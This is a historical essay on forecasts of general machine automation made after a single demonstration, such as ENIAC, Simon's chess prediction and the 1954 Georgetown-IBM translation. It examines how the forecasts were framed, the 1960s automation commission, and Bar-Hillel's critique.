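# Forecasts of general automation made after machines mastered a single skill

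## What the forecasts claimed and how to judge them

Since the first electronic computers of the 1940s, people have several times watched a machine master one mental skill and then predicted that machines would soon do most mental work. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI), made a well-known forecast of this kind at a banquet in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. His audience specialized in operations research, the use of mathematics to plan things like factory schedules. He had prepared the talk with the computer scientist Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon said that there were now machines that could think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

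Simon had little evidence for this forecast, and he acknowledged that successful programs of the kind he had in mind were "still very few" (reprinted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). One, the Logic Theorist, had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in Russell and Whitehead's treatise on logic, according to *The Logic Theorist and its children*. Another had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A.

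Similar forecasts accompanied machine arithmetic, machine translation, chess programs, the expert systems of the 1980s (programs that apply if-then rules collected from human specialists) and image recognition. They have returned with the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a code editor. A common response is that people have been too optimistic about AI before, so they probably are again. In a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) started from this argument and went back to the original texts of many early forecasts. Whether the argument works depends on what the old forecasts claimed, and their claims differed.

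### General automation, narrow systems and transfer

General automation means machines doing most of the mental work that people do for pay, not just one task or occupation. Some current definitions are stricter. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel of experts considered an AI system on sale to the public. The system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and gave 2050 as the likely year if that happened.

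A narrow system can do only the kind of task it was built for until somebody rebuilds it. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) points out that even a small change in the setting usually requires human reprogramming. A narrow system can still be very good at its task. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises a scheme that grades AI systems separately on performance and generality. The scheme places AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, above the 99th percentile of skilled adults in performance but still classes it as narrow.

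A general forecast based on a narrow success depends on transfer, which is how far ability at one kind of task brings ability at another. A narrow system can prove theorems without being able to read a contract or plan a trip, so its success doesn't show that those abilities are close behind. It is natural to assume they are, because human abilities transfer a good deal, and a person who can prove theorems can nearly always do the other two as well.

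Simon and Newell, though, held a subtler version of the idea. They expected the *method* behind a program to carry over to other tasks. They did not expect a theorem prover to draft a company's sick-leave policy, one of their own examples of a problem that no formula could solve. Their method was heuristic search, which meant trying possible steps towards a goal and using rules of thumb to choose which to try first. So a demonstration can fail to transfer because the program is useless outside its task or because the method is. Nobody at the time would have denied the first possibility, but the second was much harder to judge in 1957.

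### Three kinds of forecast

A same-skill forecast is a prediction that machines that have just demonstrated a skill will soon perform it at full scale and quality. Simon made one in the same talk when he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. At the time, several computers could play chess at a rudimentary level.

An other-skill forecast is a prediction that machines will soon have skills other than those they have mastered, up to the whole human range. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, listed things machines could already do, such as play games and handle some abstract problems, and concluded that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm".

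A labour forecast is a prediction that employers will soon no longer need people in some occupation, or in most work. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern image recognition, warned in 2016 that machines would displace radiologists. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance cites the warning and notes that radiology has since been among the best-paid specialties, with record hiring.

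The three kinds of forecast need different support. For a same-skill forecast, it may be enough to show that the program keeps improving and that nothing obvious will stop it. An other-skill forecast needs evidence that the program's ability will transfer to other skills. A labour forecast needs evidence that machines will have the relevant skills, and also a good deal of economics. Forecasters and their readers have often failed to distinguish the three. In 1959 the statistician I. J. Good moved within a few lines from a useful artificial brain to a better machine designed by the first, after which "it will no longer be necessary for people to work". Simon's 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" also sounds like a labour forecast. Read in context, as Muehlhauser did, it is an other-skill forecast, because Simon went on to say which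 jobs people would keep.

### Why a skill is not yet a job

According to *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a job usually combines several tasks, and an occupation combines jobs with different mixes of tasks. A machine with one new skill can take over only the tasks that need that skill. To replace the worker, the machine must also do the remaining tasks, or the employer must be able to split them off and give them to fewer or lower-paid people. The machine must also cost less than the worker, and lower prices must not increase sales enough to keep employment up.

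*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models how jobs are split between people and AI. Each job in the model has two tasks, and AI can either help a person with one of them or do that task alone while the person does the other. If the tasks are easy to separate (a weak bundle), AI takes over its task, the job shrinks, and workers lose out once demand for the product responds little to price. If the tasks stay together (a strong bundle), AI makes the worker better at the job and the worker keeps it. The Princeton centre describes radiologists' work as a strong bundle because, besides reading images, they talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases.

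Bank tellers are the standard historical example. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, yet teller jobs grew from 500,000 to roughly 550,000 between 1980 and 2010. Total employment grew faster, so tellers became a smaller share of it. Slate Star Codex's *Technological Unemployment* (2018) takes these figures from the economist James Bessen, via his colleague David Autor. Time's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away* reports that Bessen also examined the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census and found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance by 2010 he could attribute largely to automation.

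That last figure is only weakly reassuring, because an occupation can lose most of its workers and still appear in a census. Bessen's count also leaves out telegraph operators, whom the World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017) lists under technological obsolescence, though the distinction may not have mattered to the operators. More importantly, nearly all of this history concerns machines that could do only part of a job. A bundle of tasks protects the worker because some task in it still needs a person. If a machine could do every task, the teller figures would be of very little use for predicting what came next.

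Even specialists give very different answers depending on whether the question mentions tasks or jobs. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. A different group of respondents answered the same question about every *occupation*, and their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. Both questions told people to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so the two dates ought to be close. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap but suspected that much of it came from the wording. A reader who quotes only one of these dates as "when AI researchers expect automation" leaves out a very different answer from the same survey.

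### What to ask of each case

It helps to ask the same questions about every episode. What exactly did the machine do, and under what conditions? Who predicted what, in what words, and by what date? What had happened by that date? If the prediction came true later, when did that happen?

People often get these forecasts wrong, and a single quotation is poor evidence of what somebody expected. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found enough plain errors in the article to doubt the reporter. Even accurate quotations can support opposite readings. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell 2021) lists Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, among the optimists because he said in 1961 that something not far from a science-fiction robot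 would come out of the laboratory within 10 or 15 years. Muehlhauser counts him among the cautious, and quotes him in 1963 placing the problem of machines smarter than people "a long way in the future", if it ever arose.

A forecast also needs a date to be testable. Simon's chess prediction had one, but his "visible future" did not, so no event could have refuted it. Present-day forecasters often give dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which opened on 20 April 2026, panellists predicted the longest time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI agent completes at a given success rate, in this case 80%. With the term defined this way, nobody needs to argue about what the forecasters meant. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from the 1.5 hours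 that models had reached when the survey opened. On 8 May the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

A forecast should also be scored by someone other than the forecaster. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*) split inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers. The volunteers rated the statements true or weakly true in 42% of their assessments, which is respectable for ten-year predictions as specific as his. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned scored him at 102 out of 108, or 127 out of 147.

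In the same paper, Armstrong and colleagues ask readers to judge a forecast by what people could have known when it was made. This is difficult. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, was careful work by the most qualified people of the time. Armstrong and colleagues think it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available, but it was wildly wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who compared AI research to alchemy in 1965, was right about most of the difficulties.

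### Early, or wrong in kind

In 1957, Simon predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997. The prediction was an overforecast, meaning that its date or scope went beyond what happened in the stated time. Simon judged his 1957 predictions more generously. In Rapaport and Simon (1998), an exchange of emails, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

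Other forecasts fail however much time they are given, because the success that prompted them had little to do with what they predicted. Mitchell describes the usual source of this mistake, the first-step fallacy, which treats early success on a simple case as evidence of progress towards the final goal. She repeats an analogy from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, Hubert's brother, in which the first monkey to climb a tree claims progress towards a moon landing, although climbing more trees would never get it there.

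It can be hard to tell whether a forecast was early or wrong in kind, and the judgment can change over time. Minsky's "within a generation" looked wrong in kind to most people in 1990. By 2026 machines can do so much more of what the intellect does that "decades early" is a fair description. But the systems that made this possible learn from enormous quantities of data, and the programs Minsky was pointing to mostly did not. He may have been early about the outcome but wrong about the method. For each case, it therefore matters whether the method demonstrated in the year of the forecast is the one that eventually produced the predicted result.

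Counting failed forecasts does not show whether the forecasters were mostly too early or mostly wrong to infer general automation from a single skill, and the two errors call for different corrections. If they were mostly too early, the forecasts need later dates and wider ranges, and their failure does not support the view that general automation will never come. If the inference was mostly wrong, the question for the AI agents of 2026 is whether they can transfer what they learn to other tasks, which earlier systems could not do.

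Some forecasters also underestimated machines. Dreyfus was right about the difficulties, but he wrongly suggested that digital computers were near their limit. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish goals that need "grind", which steady effort achieves on a fairly predictable schedule, from goals that need insight, which nobody can date. Their example of the second kind is proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They argue that if building human-level AI also needs insight, any predicted date for it needs much wider margins of error, both earlier and later.

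All six cases are on the list because people remember them, and a bold forecast that failed is more memorable than a dull one that came true. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the early hype came from a few prominent voices. Nobody knows how many similar forecasts were made and forgotten. The cases can therefore show how a forecast of general automation goes wrong, sometimes in useful detail, but because the sample favors failures, it can't be used to estimate how often such forecasts fail or how likely the next one is to fail.

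## Arithmetic and the "electronic brain", 1946 to 1966

In February 1946 the US Army showed reporters a machine called ENIAC at the University of Pennsylvania. It weighed 30 tons, contained about 18,000 vacuum tubes, and could do arithmetic far faster than any machine before it. The mathematician Arthur Burks told the reporters that he was going to add 5,000 numbers together, then pushed a button, according to his account quoted in *ENIAC* (Martin, 1995). The machine finished in one second, before they had looked up. It then took 20 seconds to calculate the path of a shell that would take 30 seconds to reach its target. The same calculation took three days for a "computer", which in 1946 meant a person who calculated for a living.

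### What ENIAC could do

Before ENIAC could start on a problem, according to the War Department's *Physical Aspects, Operation of ENIAC Are Described* (1946), a scientist wrote down the equations and broke them into additions, subtractions, multiplications, divisions and square roots. Somebody then set switches and connected the machine's units so that they carried out those steps in order. ENIAC could compare two numbers and follow one of two courses depending on the result, but people had to lay out both courses beforehand.

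ENIAC's speed at arithmetic was poor evidence of how well machines would do other mental work. A fast machine helps with any task that people can break into steps, but in 1946 nobody could write down the steps for translating a letter or recognising a face. For those tasks, a machine that did 5,000 additions a second was no better than one that did five. ENIAC's ability transferred very well to other kinds of calculation, and the Army used it for weather forecasting, wind-tunnel design and the study of cosmic rays as well as for shell trajectories.

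Even in arithmetic, human work soon took up most of the time. The War Department (1946) estimated that ENIAC's first job, which Martin identifies as a feasibility calculation for the hydrogen bomb, would have taken trained human computers 100 man-years. With ENIAC it took two weeks. The machine calculated for two hours, and the rest of the time went on reviewing the results and on details of operation. Several newspapers reported that a 100-year problem had been solved in two hours. A machine ten times faster would have shortened the two weeks by less than two hours.

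### The headlines and the scientists

To study how the press described ENIAC, Martin collected 43 newspaper articles from 15 February 1946 and shortly afterwards, and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947. She sorted the nouns, adjectives and verbs, mainly those in the headlines, because earlier research suggested that headlines do much to shape public opinion. The recurring nouns were brain, robot, human, calculator and computer. The *Philadelphia Evening Bulletin* announced an electronic brain that "Thinks Faster than Einstein". The *New York Post* wrote that ENIAC "Won't Mind the Baby - Yet" but suggested that it could do almost anything else.

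The study is better evidence that such headlines existed than of how common they were. Martin found the articles among the documents of a later lawsuit and assumed they were representative. She does not say how many headlines used each word. She prints eight examples under "brain", five under "robot" and eleven under "calculator or computer", although a few of those eleven also mention Einstein or a robot. She also argues that the headlines shaped opinion for decades, and cites surveys from 1963 to 1991 in which many people still regarded computers as awesome thinking machines. They may have, but 17 years of cartoons, films and advertisements about computers could also have shaped opinion by 1963.

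Few of the headlines predicted anything. Still, a reader who hears that a machine is a brain will probably expect it to do what other brains do, so the word could work as an other-skill forecast that nobody had actually made. (AI researchers later caused similar trouble with the names they gave their programs.)

The people responsible for ENIAC were more careful. The War Department did call the machine a "mathematical robot" in its press release, but it also said there that ENIAC "cannot do creative thinking" and that mathematicians, physicists and engineers would be needed "more than ever". John Mauchly, one of the two inventors, told a high-school student that October that a calculating machine could do only arithmetic, not algebra. Somebody had to know which arithmetic to ask for, so bigger and faster machines made it more necessary to train students in mathematics.

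The War Department did go too far in expecting machines like ENIAC to make accurate long-range weather forecasts possible. This was an overforecast even though it was a same-skill forecast, requiring only more calculation. Computers greatly improved weather prediction, but small measurement errors grow so quickly that a detailed forecast for a day several weeks ahead remains worthless.

In Britain the mathematician and physicist Douglas Hartree, who had gone to Philadelphia to test ENIAC, objected publicly to the word "brain". On 1 November 1946 *The Times* ran an article about the machine headlined "An Electronic Brain". Hartree wrote to the editor at once, and the paper printed his letter the following week, calling the term misleading in a heading that included the words "No Substitute for Thought". He explained his objection in a BBC talk that December, which Jones (2016) describes in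 *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*. Hartree credited the new machines with "a limited amount of judgement" because they could choose between courses, but he considered their apparent independence an illusion because the programmer had to work out every course in advance.

Ada Lovelace had made nearly the same argument in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She warned readers against "exaggerated ideas" of its powers, writing that it could not originate anything but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She also warned that people who have overrated something remarkable tend to react by undervaluing it. The question was already familiar when Vernon wrote in *Tools for Brains* (1939), a science-fiction magazine article, that people asked whether machines could think every time somebody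 invented a new calculating machine.

Some scientists disagreed with Hartree. Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, announced a planned British computer on the BBC in November 1946 and hoped it would correspond to "a rather higher level of the brain" than the American machines. Alan Turing, who was then designing it, later said on the BBC that existing computers were not brains, but he argued that if a brain is a kind of machine, a suitably programmed computer could be a brain. Jones found that none of the BBC's speakers in these years seriously claimed that existing machines were brain-like, and that they disagreed only about future machines.

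Lovelace and Hartree were right about the machines they described. Their argument is weaker when applied to all machines, because people can order a machine to learn from examples without knowing in advance what steps it will follow.

### Berkeley and Wiener look ahead

Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive, wrote the first popular book on electronic computers, *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think* (Berkeley, 1949). He said that machines could think, but in a weaker sense than the title suggests. He defined a mechanical brain as any machine that handles information, moves it automatically from one part to another, and has flexible control over the order of its operations. By that definition, ENIAC was already thinking, and so was Simon, a device with two light bulbs and some relays that Berkeley showed readers how to build at home, according to *Conjoined Twins* in Communications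 of the ACM.

Berkeley foresaw an "automatic typist" that might read even rather illegible handwriting, an "automatic stenographer" that would type from speech, and a machine that would listen to a foreign language and translate it into English. He also imagined a machine that would question psychiatric patients for a physician. He gave no dates for these forecasts, which were about skills other than arithmetic. Machines now do all of these things to some degree.

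To show how a machine might read, Berkeley divided the space occupied by a letter into fifteen spots, each with a light sensor. The sensor in the middle of the top row was then enough to distinguish an A from an H. His step from this example to machines that read bad handwriting looks very much like the first-step fallacy. His machine stenographer would have needed a stored list of about 40 English sounds and a collection of spelling rules, whereas the machines that eventually took dictation well learned from recordings. His comparison with wartime codebreaking machines was stronger. They counted patterns and used statistics to pick out messages that might mean something, which is closer to how machines later came to read and translate.

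Berkeley also expected robot machines, by which he meant computers joined to machinery that acts, to reduce the workforce "by a great proportion" in many factories, mines and farms, but again he gave no date. He asked what an employee should do when a machine made years of acquired skill worthless, and how a businessman could sell his goods if half his customers lost their jobs.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, worried about what automatic machinery would do to workers. On 13 August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the American car workers' union (the letter is online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*). He guessed that "a critical situation is bound to arise" within "some ten to twenty years", as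 quoted in Portside's *why trade unions should fund automation* (2018). He thought that if a war forced industry to replace mobilized workers with machines, large-scale industrial unemployment might follow within two years.

In 1950 Wiener went further, arguing that an automatic machine was the exact equivalent of a slave, and that a worker who competes with slave labour must accept the economic conditions of slave labour. The result, he predicted, would be unemployment beside which "even the depression of the thirties will seem a pleasant joke" (*The Human Use of Human Beings*, quoted in The American Interest).

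As well as doing fast arithmetic, the computers Wiener imagined would be connected to gauges, thermometers and photoelectric cells, so that they could run an industrial process and correct their own errors. In a 1949 essay for *The New York Times*, which the newspaper did not publish at the time, he wrote that such machines were on the verge of being built and would make possible "the factory substantially without employees". Afflictor's *If We Can Do Anything In A Clear And Intelligible Way* takes its title from the same essay, in which Wiener said that a machine could do anything people could do in a clear and intelligible way. Lovelace and Hartree would probably have agreed, but they treated the need for clear instructions as a limit on machines, while Wiener saw it as a threat to anyone whose work was routine enough to be put into instructions.

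Time's *Science* reported on a dinner for managers in New York, with Wiener as guest of honour, at which a speaker estimated that intelligent machines would replace 7.5 million workers in ten years. American employment grew over the following decade, but we can't tell from that alone how many workers machines had replaced.

The Korean War partly tested Wiener's wartime prediction. It began in June 1950, and when it ended in 1953 American unemployment was around 3%. The mobilization was much smaller than in the Second World War, so Wiener could have argued that his condition had not been met. His main prediction had until 1969 to come true, and it looked plausible in the early 1960s.

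### The automation scare of the 1960s

American unemployment was 5.5% or higher in the early 1960s, while output per hour of work was growing unusually fast. To many people, automation seemed the obvious explanation. On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Johnson a memorandum arguing that machines were breaking the link between jobs and incomes. Its signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the writer Michael Harrington. Few of them worked with computers, unlike some of the experts the RAND Corporation surveyed about the future that year. Life (1964) called them "far-out thinkers".

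Two of the three revolutions were in weapons and human rights. The committee was most concerned with the third, "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, which it believed would give "almost unlimited productive capacity" across the economy with less and less human labour. The committee declined to predict the exact pace, but said the change was not three or four generations away and that the problems of joblessness "confront us now". It wanted the government to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right.

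As evidence, the memorandum noted that output per man-hour had risen by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, and the committee expected it to rise still faster. The committee estimated that over eight million people wanted work and had none, twice the official figure, which left out the many who had given up looking. It calculated that private industry, through its own efforts, had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962.

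The committee also repeated a much worse piece of evidence, a statement by Secretary of Labor Willard Wirtz that new machines had, on average, skills equivalent to a high school diploma. The comparison wrongly implied that a machine built for one operation could learn a different job, as a person with a diploma usually can.

Congress had meanwhile created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964 to examine the matter. Its members included Reuther, the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell and, later, Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, who took no part in recommendations about computers because his company sold them. The commission published *Technology and the American Economy* in February 1966. It wrote "We dissent from this view" in response to the idea that the country was about to produce so much that gainful employment would become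 obsolete.

The commission had two main reasons for its conclusion. First, it could find no sharp break in technical progress. Output per man-hour in the private economy had grown by about 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2% a year since 1947. Much of the acceleration came from farming. Outside farming, the rate had risen only from 2% to 2.5%, which was a substantial change but far from unlimited productive capacity. Second, new inventions spread slowly. The commission's studies suggested that a major discovery might take 14 years to reach its first commercial use and perhaps another five to have a large effect on the economy. Anything that would matter much by 1976 should therefore already have been visible in 1966.

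The second reason concerned unemployment. If each worker produces 3% more and the labour force grows by 1.5%, the economy must produce about 4.5% more to keep the unemployment rate steady, or slightly less if working hours are falling. Unemployment can therefore rise because machines improve faster or because total spending grows too slowly. The commission thought the record clearly favoured slow spending growth as the explanation. Output had grown by 5.2% a year from 1947 to 1953 but by only 2.4% a year from 1953 to 1960, and unemployment had risen. After 1960 employers kept installing machines, but output grew by slightly more than 4.5% a year, helped by tax cuts in 1964, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965.

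That is strong evidence against the committee's account of the early 1960s, but weaker evidence about the long run, because the commission considered only the next ten years and machines that could do only parts of most jobs. The commission accepted that machines put particular people out of work. It wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", and recommended public jobs for people who could not find others and a minimum income for those who could not work. Reuther and four other members signed the report but complained that it lacked urgency.

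### What happened to the work

The mass unemployment did not come. The unemployment rate, roughly 25% at the worst of the Depression, fell to 3.4% in the late 1960s, when Wiener's twenty years ended. Spending on the Vietnam War contributed a good deal to this, as The American Interest points out, but a war can create jobs only if employers still need people to fill them. The committee also expected productivity to grow ever faster, but its growth slowed markedly in the 1970s.

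Wiener was partly right about factories. The post *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* quotes an estimate that more than a million factory workers lost their jobs in the first wave of automation, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. According to The American Interest, automation hit industry hardest after the recession of 1973–74, when the public argument about it had largely ended. Lovelace's second warning applies to people who had concluded from the 1960s that automation was a false alarm and were then poorly prepared to notice its effects.

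Offices changed more slowly than salesmen or clerks expected. Companies that bought computers in the 1950s found that the machines "needed more people than anticipated to tend them", according to *We Have Never Been Digital* in Communications of the ACM, and used them mostly for simple work such as payroll. In a 1961 study of 20 companies, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that only nine of 2,800 employees affected by a new computer had been laid off. The historian Charles Yood, interviewed in Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains*, warns that this number is a little misleading because some companies moved people to other departments and relied on women leaving when they married or became pregnant.

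The 1966 commission published a projection that clerical jobs would increase from 10.7 million in 1964 to 14.6 million in 1975. Clerical employment kept growing through the 1970s, even as computers took over much of the calculating and filing. Typists and filing clerks became much rarer over the next several decades, as personal computers let other employees do their own typing and filing.

At the start of the war, about 100 human computers, mostly women with college degrees, calculated firing tables for the Army. Electronic machines took over this kind of work in the following decades, the occupation disappeared, and "computer" came to mean the machine. In this one case, a machine's mastery of a skill did eliminate a job, because the skill was nearly the whole job and people already knew how to write it out step by step. Somebody still had to prepare the problems, as Mauchly had said, and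 the Army chose six women from its computing staff to become ENIAC's first programmers.

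## Machine translation from the 1954 demonstration to the present

On 7 January 1954 an IBM 701 computer translated Russian into English in front of reporters at IBM's headquarters in New York. Mauchly had said in 1946 that a calculating machine could do only arithmetic, and the 701, which was as big as a tennis court, normally worked on problems such as rocket trajectories. An operator who knew no Russian punched each sentence onto a card, and a few seconds later the printer produced the English.

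The demonstration was the idea of Léon Dostert, a linguist at Georgetown University who had set up the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials. Hutchins writes in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that Dostert went to the field's first conference in 1952 as a sceptic and left convinced that the field needed a practical experiment more than further theory. Dostert's colleague Paul Garvin wrote the linguistic rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM turned them into a program.

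### Six rules and 250 words

The program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 Russian words, stems and endings, each with one or two English equivalents. Garvin picked the vocabulary to fit about sixty sentences. Most were about chemistry ("They prepare TNT out of coal"), but the reporters preferred the others, such as "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning".

Each dictionary entry carried code numbers that determined which rule applied. The simplest rule changed the word order, as when the Russian *gyeneral mayor* becomes "major general" in English. According to IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), *gyeneral* carried the number 21 and *mayor* the number 110. Whenever the program reached a 110, it checked the previous word for a 21, and if it found one, it printed the two words in reverse order.

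Another rule chose between meanings. The stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle", depending on its ending. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) shows how the program translated *ugla*, which it split into *ugl-* and *-a*. The entry for the stem listed "coal" first and "angle" second, and carried the code 121, which made the program check the next entry for a 221 (take the first equivalent) or a 222 (take the second). The ending *-a* had a 222, so the program chose "angle". A separate rule then added "of" before it. For *uglya*, which has a different ending, the program chose "coal".

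That rule used a real regularity of Russian, but some of the others worked only because Garvin knew which sentences the program would translate. The verb *yavlyayetsya* could be translated as "appears" or "constitutes", and the program chose between them using a code on the preceding word. Garvin gave "Vladimir" the code for "appears" and "understanding" the code for "constitutes". This worked for the sentence about Vladimir's late arrival and for "International understanding constitutes an important factor in decision of political questions". But the program would have wrongly used "appears" in a sentence saying that Vladimir constituted a danger to the state.

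None of the sentences was a question, contained a negative or had more than one clause. Hutchins concludes that the program could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same few patterns if Garvin had added words to the dictionary, but that the general sentences depended on codes written just for them. The program did produce the translations, but because the same person had chosen both the sentences and the rules, the quality of the translations was very weak evidence of how the program would do on a page he had not seen.

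### "Five, perhaps three" years

Dostert predicted that in "five, perhaps three years" electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". He seems to have meant technical fields by "functional areas". He expected to start with a separate dictionary for each field, because a word in a chemistry paper usually has one specialised meaning, and to move on to everyday language after gaining experience.

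Dostert also estimated that scientific and technical literature might need as many as 100 rules. *It's all done by machine* (Ubell, 1954), a front-page report in the *New York Herald Tribune*, gave the estimate as 100 rules for 20,000 words. That is 80 times the vocabulary of the demonstration with only about 17 times as many rules, so Dostert was assuming that he had already overcome most of the difficulty. Ubell wrote that the scientists hoped such machines would be freely translating all languages within a few years, and that a machine would eventually handle "She taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework". Hutchins found the prediction about that sentence in no other newspaper and thinks Ubell probably made it himself.

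Nearly all of these forecasts were about translation itself. IBM and Dostert said a machine that had translated sixty sentences would go on to translate books. The press release contains no prediction that machines would soon master other kinds of mental work, or that translators would lose their jobs.

IBM's press release also says that the computer "cannot think independently" and that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English one out at the other. It calls the event a "scientific sample" and quotes Dostert's description of it as "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. It warns that translating this small part of two languages had required two and a half times as many instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile, but few newspapers repeated this. Newspapers could also easily omit Dostert's qualifiers,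 "may well" and "important functional areas". *Georgetown-IBM experiment*, a list of the press coverage, includes a Toronto headline that read "Electronic translations possible in five years".

Later translation systems did not descend from the 1954 system as later aeroplanes did from the Wrights', although the Kitty Hawk comparison implied that they would. When Georgetown received a large grant in 1956, its researchers studied the 1954 codes for a few months and abandoned them. Dostert's 100 rules are therefore a fairly pure case of the first-step fallacy. His date was also too optimistic, since the Georgetown project still needed people to correct its output in 1962.

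The demonstration was very effective publicity, though. The Soviet Union started its own research soon afterwards. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, estimated that the world spent little more than $10,000 on machine translation in 1952 and about $3 million in 1958, when the field employed the equivalent of 200 to 250 people full time.

### The box in the pen

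Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, believed that in June 1952 he had probably been the only person in the world spending more than half his time on machine translation. Late in 1958 he visited nearly all the American research groups and became convinced that many of them were pursuing an unrealistic goal, which he called fully automatic high-quality translation. He used the term for translation that met the standard of an average qualified translator without anyone correcting the result.

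Bar-Hillel's best-known argument is in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to his 1960 survey. His example is the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story in which a boy called Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, and many languages have different words for the two. Any English reader knows immediately that the box was in a playpen, because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. Grammar and dictionaries don't provide that knowledge, and no translation program had it.

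One possible answer was to have the machine process more of the text. Warren Weaver, the mathematician whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research, had suggested that anyone who can see enough words on either side of an ambiguous word can determine its meaning. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true of intelligent readers, who also use their own knowledge. A machine could store the whole book about Little John and still lack information about the size of a playpen.

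Adding rules did not help much either. A rule that interprets "pen" as a writing instrument whenever the word "inkstand" appears nearby gets "The pen was in the inkstand" right but "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong. A programmer can add another rule for the second sentence, but it will cover only the cases the programmer has thought of, and the next sentence may depend on some other fact about the world.

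Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that somebody should simply give the machine the facts. He thought this "utterly chimerical", because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia and even that would not be enough. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five and fewer than nine, ten, eleven, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing each one, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the right inferences at the right time.

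Bar-Hillel's argument is very strong against the programs of 1960, but he also claimed that no "existing or imaginable" program could choose the right meaning of "pen". His evidence about imaginable programs was that he and his colleagues could not imagine one that could.

Bar-Hillel also explained why progress had looked faster than it was. Multiplying the choices for each word in a twenty-word Russian sentence might give tens of thousands of possible English renderings. A program that settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four cuts that number to 81. The task then looks nearly finished, but the four remaining words are the hard ones. He expected them to take many times the effort already spent, and he expected a few per cent of cases to remain unsolved whatever the effort.

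He admitted that sentences like the one about the pen might be rare, and that a whole scientific article might not contain any. But if a machine makes such mistakes even occasionally and cannot flag them, he argued, a person has to check everything. He therefore recommended a partnership between a machine and a human editor. He particularly disliked the idea of programs that would produce smooth English and be right about 95% of the time, because readers could not tell which sentences were wrong.

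In 1960, Bar-Hillel wrote that only machines that could learn might ever translate well consistently. But in *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) said that the quality of automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators" and called speculation about learning machines premature at best.

### The ALPAC report

In April 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories. It advised the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which had been paying for the research. Much of its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), is about human translators, because the committee wanted to know whether the government needed machine translation at all.

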